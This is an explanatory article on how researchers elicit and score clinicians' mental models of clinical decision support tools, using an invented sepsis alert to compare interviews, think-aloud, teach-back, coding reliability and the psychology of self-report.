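# Eliciting clinicians' mental models of medical decision support: what the methods can and cannot reveal

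## What a clinician's mental model of a decision tool is

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, alerts, scores or explanations about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to warn of dangerous drug combinations, estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, mark suspicious areas on scans and suggest diagnoses. The clinician usually makes the final decision, but this protects the patient only if the clinician can tell good advice from bad. That ability depends partly on the clinician's beliefs about what information the software uses, which patients it handles well and where it tends to go wrong. Psychologists call such a set of beliefs a mental model.

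Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they have people talk, draw, sort cards or answer test questions, and then infer their beliefs from the responses. This is called elicitation, and most of its methods are older than medical AI.

### The tools

The oldest decision tools follow written rules. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional design as software that matches a patient's characteristics to a computerised clinical knowledge base and shows the clinician the resulting assessment or recommendation. Such programs date back to the 1970s, when they were slow, poorly integrated with other systems and often confined to academic research.

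Other tools contain a model that an algorithm has learned from the records of past patients. The algorithm identifies combinations of findings that preceded bad outcomes, without anyone writing down which combinations are dangerous. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* mainly distinguishes between these two forms and treats large language models, which generate text in reply to written questions, as a recent addition. The boundaries are partly a matter of preference. The German-language article *AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* separates knowledge bases that help clinicians draw their own conclusions from fixed rules that automate the decision, and puts all AI in a third class.

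Researchers who study how well clinicians understand a tool need a way to check the clinician's account against the tool itself. With a written rule, they can compare the account to the text. The developer of a learned model can list its inputs, but the way they combine may be too intricate to read off, so someone has to run the model on many cases to see how it behaves. A language model is harder still to check against, because the clinician can ask it anything and the answer may change with the wording. Even written rules are not always transparent to clinicians. *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* argues that both rule-based and learned tools are black boxes to the physician, since their suggestions arrive without the supporting evidence or guideline. That claim is too broad to fit every product, but a rule that never appears on the screen is no easier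 for a clinician to learn than a neural network.

### An invented sepsis alert

An invented sepsis alert makes the distinctions in this field easier to see. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Once an hour, the alert takes six items from each patient's record: heart rate, respiratory rate, temperature, lactate (a substance in the blood that often rises in severe illness), white cell count, and whether anyone has ordered antibiotics. A model trained on past admissions turns these into a risk score, and the alert fires when the score passes a threshold.

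The alert misses immunosuppressed patients who have sepsis without a fever, and none of its six inputs records the state of a patient's immune system. It also often fires only after a doctor has suspected sepsis, because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, and that order raises the score.

### Where the idea of a mental model comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time to anticipate events and decide what to do. His example, which *Reasoning about possibilities* retells, was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with a crank and geared shafts that predicted the tides even though it looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. Philip Johnson-Laird later developed his own theory while explaining how people understand discourse. In his theory, a mental model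 is iconic, meaning that its structure corresponds as far as possible to the structure of the situation. For example, someone who hears that the fork is left of the plate and the plate is left of the cup has a model with the three objects in that order, and can read from it that the fork is left of the cup.

Two books titled *Mental Models* came out in 1983, one by Johnson-Laird and the other a collection edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie note that Johnson-Laird's treatment is fairly general, while the collection's chapters take up specific examples such as heat, electricity and falling objects. The collection is more useful here because its opening chapter is about people using machines.

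In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Donald Norman describes watching experienced users solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators. They thought aloud as they worked, and he questioned them afterwards. They pressed the clear button repeatedly, even on machines that did not need clearing before a new problem. This was a sensible habit because it saved them from having to remember which machines did. Most of them had used several calculators and mixed up the features. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget the details of a system, especially one they have not used for some time, and they confuse similar devices. The models don't have to be accurate, as long as they get the user to a workable result.

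Some of this evidence was informal, as Norman says, and using a calculator is very different from working on a hospital ward. But a nurse who works at two hospitals with different sepsis alerts is in much the same position as his calculator users.

Norman described the properties of mental models but did not quite define them. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, complained that the term was used everywhere but rarely defined explicitly. They compared the purposes that different fields assigned to mental models and found three in common: describing, explaining and predicting. They defined a mental model as the mechanism by which a person can describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They warned that if the term covers everything a person knows, researchers will end up reporting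 that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks", and they conceded that their own definition did not fully remove this problem. Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, opened with the same complaint about missing definitions. Even so, Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2023), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, still define mental models by the same three purposes.

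A clinician's mental model of a decision tool is the set of beliefs they use to describe, explain and predict how the tool behaves. These beliefs can be wrong and still guide what the clinician does.

### Trust, attitude and general knowledge of AI

Trust is a willingness to depend on the tool, an attitude is a leaning for or against it, and satisfaction is being pleased with it. Beliefs about how the tool behaves may influence all three, which is a good reason to measure those beliefs separately. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) hold that an explanation persuades people only because they come to understand how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. If so, a trust questionnaire cannot also serve as a test of understanding. Suppose two doctors both rate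 their trust in the sepsis alert at eight out of ten. One knows that it misses immunosuppressed patients without fever and checks those patients herself. The other assumes that it allows for immune status, and so is unlikely to catch the error.

The line between a mental model and an attitude toward a tool is not perfectly clear. Norman found that people's models include how sure they are of each part. One calculator user he studied avoided the memory function because she wasn't sure what the clear button would erase. A specific doubt like hers is part of the mental model, unlike a general unease about machines.

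Beliefs about AI as a class are also distinct from an understanding of a particular tool. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) cites research that attributes people's resistance to AI to their view of it as opaque, emotionless, rigid, autonomous and nonhuman. A doctor may hold this view, or a much better informed one, without knowing that the alert on her own ward uses antibiotic orders. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Some aimed to evaluate people's understanding of a specific system, while others explored beliefs and lay theories about a whole class of systems. Only the first kind can show whether a clinician understands the tool she is using.

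### The patient, the tool and the combination

Even a study of one tool on one ward can mix up beliefs about different things. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish a person's mental models of the domain, of how the AI processes information, and of how human and AI abilities complement each other. In their example, monitoring software flags a sudden drop in temperature to an engineer. She sees what set off the flag, recognises that somebody has probably opened a window in winter, and concludes that she can judge this case better than the software.

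In medicine the domain is the patient's problem. For example, a man on chemotherapy may be confused and breathing fast but have no fever, and the sepsis alert has not fired. His doctor may know that such patients can have a serious infection without a fever, which is a belief about the patient. She may know that the alert tends to miss such cases, which is a belief about the tool. She may also have a belief about how to combine the two. She may conclude that the lack of an alert should count for little here, but that for a patient nobody has examined since midnight, the alert might well fire before she notices a problem.

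If this doctor treats the man for sepsis, her decision is correct but reveals almost nothing about her model of the alert, because she might have made the same decision from medical knowledge alone, with no idea how the alert works. A study that records only final decisions cannot distinguish a doctor who understands the alert from one who does not. Holstein and Satzger built their framework from existing theories, including one about how human teams work, and did not test it on anyone. They also expect the three models to influence one another in practice. The distinction is still useful because each object calls for different questions.

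### What the tool does and how it works inside

Beliefs about a tool are broadly of two types. A functional model covers what the tool does in which situations, and a structural model covers how it works inside. A night nurse may have the functional knowledge that the sepsis alert usually goes off after the doctor has seen the patient, but be unable to explain the delay. A pharmacist may have the structural knowledge that antibiotic orders are among the inputs, but not have worked out that this input causes the delay. Similarly, Kelvin's tide-predicting machine gave the right outputs through a mechanism unlike the real one.

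The functional part seems more urgent for catching errors, above all the error boundary, which separates the cases a tool handles well from those on which it tends to fail. Structural knowledge helps in situations the clinician has not met before. For example, surgeons often order antibiotics to prevent infection in patients who have none. Someone who knows that the order raises the score can predict that the alert will be more likely to fire for such patients, without having seen it happen. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a research workshop, cite several older studies in which understanding a system's inner mechanisms improved performance, learning and the transfer of skills.

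People also describe AI in ways that fit neither type. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy found studies that framed AI systems through analogies or as human-like. A nurse might call an alert "a nervous junior doctor". That description may predict the alert's false alarms quite well but be a poor guide to when it won't fire, and a scoring sheet with columns for function and structure has no obvious place for it.

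### From a belief to a score

Researchers turn a clinician's belief into a number in three steps. In elicitation, they get the clinician to express the belief. In representation, they put what the clinician expressed into a fixed form, such as a coded transcript, a diagram or a list of predictions. In scoring, they compare that form with a reference model, the account of how the tool actually behaves. Suppose a researcher asks a nurse when the sepsis alert fires, and she answers, "When they spike a temperature or the lactate comes back high." The researcher records two propositions and finds that she has named two of the six inputs and neither of the weaknesses that the reference model lists.

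Each step can go wrong. The nurse may know about the antibiotics but not have thought to mention them. The researcher may take her to mean that the alert never fires without a fever or a high lactate, which she did not say. The reference model may be wrong if it comes from the manufacturer's description and the tool behaves differently on this hospital's patients.

Norman's notation distinguishes the target system, *t*; an accurate conceptual model of it, C(*t*); the user's mental model, M(*t*); and the scientist's model of the user's model, C(M(*t*)). Scoring compares C(M(*t*)) with C(*t*) and does not measure M(*t*) directly, so a low score may mean that the user understands the system poorly, that the scientist has misdescribed a good understanding, or that C(*t*) is wrong. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, call the match between a user's model and the system's actual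 functioning vital, and they treat how to survey users' models validly as an open question.

Some researchers assume a mental model, calculate how a person with that model would perform, and adjust its parameters until the calculation fits the person's real performance. Rouse and Morris warned that a close fit shows only that the model is good enough to predict that performance. They observed that researchers fairly often concluded that the person had the model, which a close fit does not show. Similarly, a doctor who disregards the absence of an alert in chemotherapy patients may know that the alert can miss cases in these patients, or may disregard its absence in every patient.

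A measure's reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when a nurse answers again a week later, a second researcher codes the same transcript, or an equivalent set of cases replaces the first. Its validity is how well it captures what researchers claim it captures. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, clinicians might give the statement "I understand how the sepsis alert works" the same rating every month, but their ratings might reflect only their confidence. An unreliable measure will tend to agree poorly with any other measure.

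Mental models are hard to measure by these standards. If they are as unstable as Norman thought, a sound test may still give different results a month apart because the nurse taking it has forgotten something. Measuring a mental model can also change it. Mueller and colleagues point out that experimental procedures make participants explain the system to themselves without being told to. A doctor who has never wondered why the alert comes late may work it out during an interview, and the transcript will then show an understanding that she did not have on the ward that morning.

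### How researchers choose a method

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy compared how the 88 studies defined mental models, how they elicited them, what type of model each method presupposed, and how all this varied across types of AI system. The choice of method followed the characteristics of the system and the customs of the research community more than any theoretical commitment, particularly for predictive and explainable AI and for self-driving and driver-assistance vehicles. The review covers AI systems in general, so it does not establish that the same is true of medical research, but it probably is, since many clinical tools are predictive systems. When two studies reach different conclusions about how well clinicians understand such tools, part of the difference may come from the methods the researchers were used to.

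Sanchez, Yun and colleagues sort the methods into four families. In researcher-led verbalisation, the researcher asks questions and the participant answers, in an interview or in writing. In participant-led verbalisation, the participant mostly directs the account, either by thinking aloud while using the system or by explaining it as if to a learner ("teach-back"). Structured judgements include comprehension scales and prediction tests, in which participants predict the system's output before seeing it. In artefact-based methods, the participant makes or arranges something, for example by drawing freely or sorting cards.

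This grouping is based on what the participant does, and it puts some dissimilar methods together. Asking a nurse to rate how well she understands the sepsis alert and asking her to predict whether it will fire for the next ten patients are both structured judgements, but only her predictions can be checked against what the alert does. Observing whether she follows the alert during a shift fits none of the four groups, because she states no belief and the researcher has to infer one from her actions.

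## Interviews and thinking aloud

The most direct way to find out what a clinician believes about a tool is to get her to talk about it. She can answer a researcher's questions, go back over a case she remembers, explain the tool to a learner, or think aloud as she works. What the resulting transcript reveals about her mental model depends largely on what the researcher asked her to do.

### The semi-structured interview

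In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a written guide of topics and open questions, but can change their order and follow up on interesting answers. The guide usually starts with the clinician's job and her experience with the tool, then moves from broad questions to narrow ones. When an answer is vague, the researcher asks for an example but doesn't supply any facts about the tool. The recording is later transcribed word for word.

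The wording of a question largely determines the kind of answer the researcher gets. If the researcher asks a nurse "What do you think of the alert?", she may answer that it goes off all night and nobody takes it seriously. This mostly expresses an attitude, and her only claim about the alert's behaviour is that it fires often, without saying for whom. If the researcher asks "Which patient would it miss?", she has to either make a claim about the error boundary or admit that she has no idea, which her answer to the broad question would not have revealed. She might name a chemotherapy patient without a fever, which matches the reference model, or a patient whose lactate result is still with the laboratory, which the researcher can check by running the model with that value missing.

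The narrow question implies that the alert misses some patients. If that has never occurred to her, she may make up a plausible answer from what she knows about sepsis rather than from any belief about the tool. If the researcher asks the broad question first, the transcript at least separates her unprompted beliefs from the prompted ones. The researcher can also ask whether she has seen the alert miss such a patient, heard about it in training or is working it out as she speaks. Her answer to this is only partly reliable, because people often misreport what led them to a judgement.

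### Going back over a real case

In the critical decision method, the interviewer asks about a single incident from the clinician's own experience instead of asking general questions, and goes over it with the clinician in several passes. For example, a doctor might recall a night when the sepsis alert fired for a man who had just had bowel surgery, and she decided not to treat him for sepsis.

1. She tells the story from beginning to end without interruption. In this version, the alert was simply a false alarm.
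2. The researcher tells the story back to her, and together they build a timeline and mark the points at which she made a decision or changed her mind. It emerges that she looked at the drug chart before she looked at the patient.
3. At each of these points, the researcher asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen and what else she considered. She says that she was looking for antibiotics, because surgeons order them routinely and the order sets off the alert.
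4. The researcher changes the facts. If the man had not been on antibiotics, what would she have done? She says that she would have taken blood cultures at once.

The third pass brought out a correct structural belief that she might never have mentioned in a general interview, and the fourth suggests that she acts on it. But the method is slow and depends on memory. She now knows that the man did not have sepsis, which may make her reasoning that night seem clearer than it was. The choice of incident also matters. Clinicians easily remember an alert that woke them up for nothing. They are less likely to remember a case in which the alert did not fire, although its most dangerous errors are among those cases.

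Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a simpler form of incident recall in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*. In interviews averaging 35 minutes, they spoke with five physicians and a nurse who had all used the sepsis module in Epic, a widely used electronic health record. Each participant recalled a recent sepsis case and described what information led to the diagnosis, then discussed how they used the module and what they thought of it. Zhang and colleagues used the interviews to map the steps by which clinicians diagnose sepsis, and reported that the participants found the module useless or even saw it as an intimidating competitor. These findings describe how clinicians handle patients and their attitudes toward the module.

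Cued recall relies less on unaided memory. The researcher records the clinician at work, for example with screen capture or a small head-mounted camera, and soon afterwards plays the recording back, pausing it so she can say what she was thinking at that moment. This suits a busy ward because she can work in silence and explain herself later. But the replay also shows her things she overlooked. If she missed a lactate value beside an alert, she may see it in the replay and sincerely say that she took it into account. Researchers therefore ask her to separate what she remembers thinking from what occurs to her as she watches, though she may not always be able to tell them apart.

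### Teach-back

In research on mental models, teach-back is a method in which the participant teaches the researcher how a system works, whereas in hospitals the term usually means asking a patient to repeat instructions in their own words. In a study, a nurse might explain the sepsis alert to a researcher playing a new colleague. The researcher then repeats the explanation, and the nurse corrects it until she is satisfied, which reduces the risk that the researcher has misunderstood her.

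Teaching also forces her to connect facts that she could leave separate in an interview. If the pretend colleague asks why the alert tends to come after the doctor, she has to link the delay to the antibiotic order or admit she can't explain it. But as in an interview, she may work out the link only as she speaks. She may also repeat a training slide that doesn't affect what she does on shift.

### Thinking aloud

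In concurrent thinking aloud, the clinician uses the tool on real or simulated cases and says whatever goes through her mind. She first practises thinking aloud on an unrelated task, such as mental arithmetic, until it feels natural. The researcher then gives her the cases and says little except to remind her to keep talking when she falls silent.

The researcher stays quiet so that the doctor voices her thoughts without explaining them, a distinction drawn by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. Voicing a thought can mean saying something that is already in words, or finding words for something that isn't, such as the shape of a temperature chart. Either may slow her down, but Ericsson and Simon held that neither should alter the course of her thinking, because she reports only what already has her attention. To explain a thought, she has to retrieve or construct further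 information, such as a reason, and this can change what she thinks next. A doctor who mutters "lactate's four, that's new, I'll go and see him" is voicing her thoughts. If the researcher asks why she believes the alert this time, she has to find a justification, and may start to prefer whichever decision is easiest to justify.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this theory in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The studies compared people who talked while performing a task with people who performed it silently under matching conditions. Plain thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with a correlation of −0.03 that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions performed better than the silent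 groups. All the procedures tended to make the tasks take longer.

Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the pooled result is good evidence that thinking aloud does little harm on average. However, some experiments have found that talking hinders people when they try to recognise faces or solve puzzles that depend on a sudden insight. Reading a scan may be partly like recognising a face, so the average is less reassuring for radiology than for a task such as interpreting blood results. The extra time that thinking aloud takes could also matter in an emergency.

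Explaining a tool can improve clinicians' understanding of it, so a study that asks them to explain themselves may overrate their everyday grasp of the tool. Plain thinking aloud can underrate that grasp, because people tend not to voice what they take for granted. A doctor who has known for years that antibiotic orders trigger the alert may discount the alert without comment, and her transcript will look like that of a doctor who doesn't know about the link. To reveal such a belief, the researcher needs cases where it would change the doctor's response, such as two similar surgical patients, only one of whom is on antibiotics.

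### From transcript to coded propositions

To score a transcript, the researcher first divides it into statements and rewrites each as a proposition, a single claim that can be true or false. Suppose a nurse says of the sepsis alert, "It's useless on oncology, they never get a temperature." She is claiming that the tool works badly on the oncology ward and that patients there often have no fever. She also hints that the alert depends on temperature, and the researcher needs a rule for whether hints count.

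These rules go into a codebook, which defines each code and gives examples. One set of codes might record whether a proposition concerns the patient, the tool or the combination of the two. Another might separate functional from structural beliefs. The researcher compares the propositions about the tool with the reference model only after coding them, and marks each as right, wrong or impossible to check.

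Because coding involves judgement, two people often code the same transcript independently. The percentage of statements on which they agree is a poor guide to how well they did, since two coders who assigned codes at random would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this. If P<sub>o</sub> is the proportion of statements on which the coders agree, and P<sub>e</sub> is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the code, then

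κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Suppose two coders read 50 statements about the sepsis alert and decide whether each one names an input to the alert, and whether it names a kind of patient the alert would miss.

| | Names an input | Names a patient the alert would miss |
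|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 20 | 0 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 20 | 40 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

For inputs, each coder says yes to half the statements. By chance, they would both say yes to a quarter (0.5 × 0.5) and both say no to another quarter, so P<sub>e</sub> is 0.5 and kappa is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. For missed patients, each coder says yes to only a tenth, so by chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82% of the statements. They actually agree on only 80%, and they never both read the same statement as naming a missed patient. Clinicians probably mention a tool's weaknesses less often than its general features, so a single agreement figure for all of a study's codes could hide a failure on the code that matters most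 for oversight.

A high kappa shows that the coding is reliable, but not that the account is true. Two coders can agree perfectly that a doctor said the sepsis alert allows for a weakened immune system, even though the alert does not. She may not even believe what she said, and may have made it up to avoid seeming ignorant. Coders with the same training may also misread an answer in the same way.

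Many qualitative researchers resolve coding disagreements by discussion instead. *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. One researcher read the transcripts of 16 interviews and built a codebook from them. Two others independently applied it to four of the interviews. All three then returned to the text and discussed their differences until they agreed, renaming and merging codes as they went. This can produce a better codebook than calculating agreement would, but the final codes cannot show how often the coders first read a passage differently.

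### What clinicians say they want to know

Mingels and colleagues coded interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians described their experience with AI and the information about AI models that they had received and would like. Everyone then commented on three documents about the same model, which came from a public repository: a technical summary for developers, a one-page sheet for clinicians, and a checklist that researchers use when they publish prediction models.

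The clinicians wanted to know which patients a model had learned from, how well it performed in terms that mattered for treatment, and when they should not use it. They wanted this information inside the software, with further detail for those who had time to read it. One asked whether a model that had learned only from patients at one stage of cancer spread would still suit a patient at the next. This question about an error boundary shows that the clinician knows what to ask about models in general, but it doesn't show that they know how any particular model behaves. The study elicited what clinicians wanted, and Mingels and colleagues add that many seemed to lack a deep understanding of AI, which may have limited their ability to say what they needed.

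Later in the year, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 16 interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, this time using concepts from the social study of science. The first analysis had produced themes about information, and the second produced themes about knowledge, value and responsibility. For example, they found that clinicians cared about whether a tool added something to their own practice, while AI experts gave more weight to performance figures. The two analyses show how far the findings of an interview study depend on the questions that researchers bring to the coding. Because both papers used the same transcripts, the second does not independently confirm the first.

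Most of the follow-up concerns values and attitudes, but one passage comes close to describing a belief about how a tool behaves. Some clinicians had taught themselves about a tool by changing the inputs and watching the output. One said that for an unusually fit 80-year-old they would enter an age of 70, to see how a more vigorous patient would respond to the treatment. This assumes that the tool's prediction for an average 70-year-old also holds for a fit 80-year-old. Whether it does depends on what the model has learned about age. Finding out would require comparing its predictions with what happened to fit 80-year-olds, and an interview about information needs gave nobody a reason to do that.

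Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland for *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*. Closed-loop devices record brain signals and adjust their electrical stimulation in response. Nine of the clinicians saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or the number of layers in a network. Eleven voiced concerns about the output, including its safety and benefit to patients, and only three spontaneously mentioned an interest in formal methods of explaining AI.

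These are again wishes and attitudes. People in an open interview mention what occurs to them, so the figure of nine does not mean that the other eleven wanted technical detail. Clinicians who are not interested in layers may still care how a device behaves. Seven of the clinicians stressed a functional matter, the need for clear safety limits on what the device could do, for instance while a patient was driving.

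One participant, a clinician, did describe how a particular model worked. In a past research project, a hormone level predicted the outcome, which pleased the data scientist. The clinician called this nonsense, because the hormone only indicated that a patient was taking a drug reserved for the very sick. The antibiotic order has a similar role in the invented sepsis alert. Asking participants about past surprises with AI might have drawn out more beliefs of this kind than asking which explanations they preferred.

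### When the clinicians know the tool

People who use a tool every day should have more specific beliefs about it. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had all worked daily for four years with software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. They also interviewed 10 AI experts. One of their three main themes was "users' mental models", which covered 111 of the 266 quotations they sorted.

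Despite its name, the theme covers much more than beliefs about how a tool behaves. Its three parts are knowledge, experience and attitude, and it includes the views that younger doctors trust AI more readily and that doctors who resist AI will fall behind. A radiologist could express these views about colleagues and the profession without knowing anything about the software she uses.

Other interview statements are about the software. Radiologists said that they had learned where it often went wrong and checked those findings again. They said it repeatedly mistook nipple shadows, heart monitor leads and bone artefacts for disease. These are functional beliefs about an error boundary, and the radiologists seem to act on them. They mostly concern false alarms, which are easy to notice because the software marks the image. When it misses something, there is no mark, so the radiologist discovers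 the error only if she sees the abnormality herself.

Nobody checked these beliefs against the software's actual performance. Doing so would have been difficult because the researchers presented no common case, screenshot or output, and each radiologist talked about whatever system she had used. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong acknowledge that this makes some of the answers hard to compare. Specialists rated how well each interview question fitted the study's aims and gave every question the top score. These ratings support the choice of questions, but they don't show whether a radiologist who says she knows the software's weaknesses is right.

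### Reactions to a working tool

Some researchers give clinicians a working tool and listen to what they say as they use it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) first joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds and interviewed some of the clinicians afterwards, to learn how clinicians reason and what help they might want before they had seen any of the AI displays. Then 25 physicians in specialist training thought aloud as they worked through four difficult sepsis cases, three with an AI display and one without. The study used seven displays, which showed information such as a risk score, the patient's unusual features or the treatments other doctors had chosen.

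The displays clearly affected what the physicians thought about. For one patient, every display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered giving diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Physicians also sometimes reconsidered their intended treatment when a display showed that few other doctors had chosen it. The groups were small, but an interview about preferences could hardly have produced this finding.

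This finding is about influence, however, and a doctor can take up a suggestion without knowing where it came from. The coding followed the physicians' hypotheses about the patient, their uncertainties and their plans, and recorded what part the AI had played. Beliefs about the tool still appear in the quotations. One physician said that its advice seemed to rest on data from 100 patients, which is broadly right, since the system drew on the 100 most similar patients in its records. But the researchers had given everyone a short summary of how the system worked, so the physician may have been recalling that summary.

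Sivaraman and colleagues asked the physicians to describe their thinking as if to trainees shadowing them. This is closer to explaining than to voicing thoughts, and judging by the evidence Fox and colleagues collected, it may have made the physicians reason more carefully than they would have alone.

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) could compare direct questions with observation of the same clinicians. For 18 months they followed a Norwegian team developing software to predict a baby's risk of cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. Three hospital clinicians tried the software on nine infants, and one researcher spent 73 hours observing in the clinic. The developers had first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the software. Even with mock-ups in front of them, the clinicians could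 not give useful answers.

The developers then showed the clinicians predictions without explanations, always after they had decided on further care. The first prediction, a 1% risk, matched the clinicians' own view, and they did little more than shrug. The prediction for the second infant was also 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked whether she could see what in the video had led to it. The developers then built a graph of the predicted risk for every five seconds of video, so that the clinicians could replay the suspicious parts and judge for themselves. For the eighth infant, the software predicted a 76% risk, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. The graph prompted them to return to the video and make a further assessment. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

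This is good evidence that clinicians may be unable to say in advance what they want from an unfamiliar tool. It is weaker evidence against interviews in general, because a clinician who has used a tool for years has far more to report. The observations were meant to show which explanations the clinicians needed, so any beliefs about the software came up by chance. In the third infant's video, the graph rose towards the end, and the clinicians noticed a clenched fist at that point, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy. One of them said she could now compare what she saw with what the model saw. She was assuming that the fist had raised the model's risk estimate, but the graph showed only when the risk rose, and something else in those seconds may have caused the rise. To check her belief, the developers would have had to run the model on similar movements with the fist open and with it closed.

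## How far clinicians' reports about themselves can be trusted

When the clinician linked the clenched fist to the rise on the graph, she was inferring a cause she could not see. People may explain their own judgements in much the same way. A doctor who says "I ignored the alert because his lactate was normal" may be recalling what she thought at the time, or she may be working out afterwards what would have been a sensible reason. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s, and the answer affects how much researchers can learn by asking clinicians why they followed or rejected a tool's advice.

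### The case against self-reports

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, they draw on general theories about what causes such a response and name whatever seems plausible. These theories are often right, so the explanation may be too, but on this view it is still a guess that an outsider could have made.

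In one of their studies, interviewers in a shop asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

People also credited influences that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib from some versions made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

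A third experiment is closer to decision support. Sixty students estimated how people on average had behaved in three psychology experiments, and some of them first learned how one particular person had behaved. Their estimates moved strongly toward this case for some of the experiments and not at all for others, but the students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree for all three. A risk score that a doctor sees before making her own estimate could influence her in a similar way, and she might be no better than the students at judging how much.

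In the most revealing experiment, participants read a long file on a woman applying to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each rating. The researchers could calculate each detail's actual average effect by comparing the ratings from different versions of the file.

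Participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects on their ratings of the applicant's intelligence. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her and close to zero for her sympathy and flexibility. A separate group, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect people's ratings. Their guesses closely resembled the participants' reports and were about as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same commonly held theories. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

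Researchers can easily apply that standard in a hospital. Suppose a doctor says she discounted the sepsis alert because surgeons routinely order antibiotics. A researcher can outline the case to the doctor's colleagues and ask why a doctor might have discounted the alert. If they give the same reason, her explanation may still be true, but it doesn't show that she has special insight into her own reasoning.

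Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Some explanations that they counted as errors may also have been partly true. In one study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them more likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. About half of the students who gave the expected answer would therefore have given it anyway, and one who said "My mother uses Tide" could have been right.

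Critics objected that the theory never clearly defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of the job application experiment, using different statistical tests, found that participants had some access to the influences on their judgements. The original analysis compared group averages, so a participant who correctly reported liking the applicant less for spilling the coffee would seem mistaken if most others liked her more for it.

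### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on whether the person ever had the requested information in mind. People can report what they attended to if the researcher asks about it specifically and soon afterwards. If they never attended to it, they have to infer an answer. On this account, the failures came largely from asking people about things they had never noticed.

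Both sides used a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it moving. They then typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in several steps did mention the hint. The others seemed to reach the answer all at once, so they may have attended to the hint too briefly to remember it.

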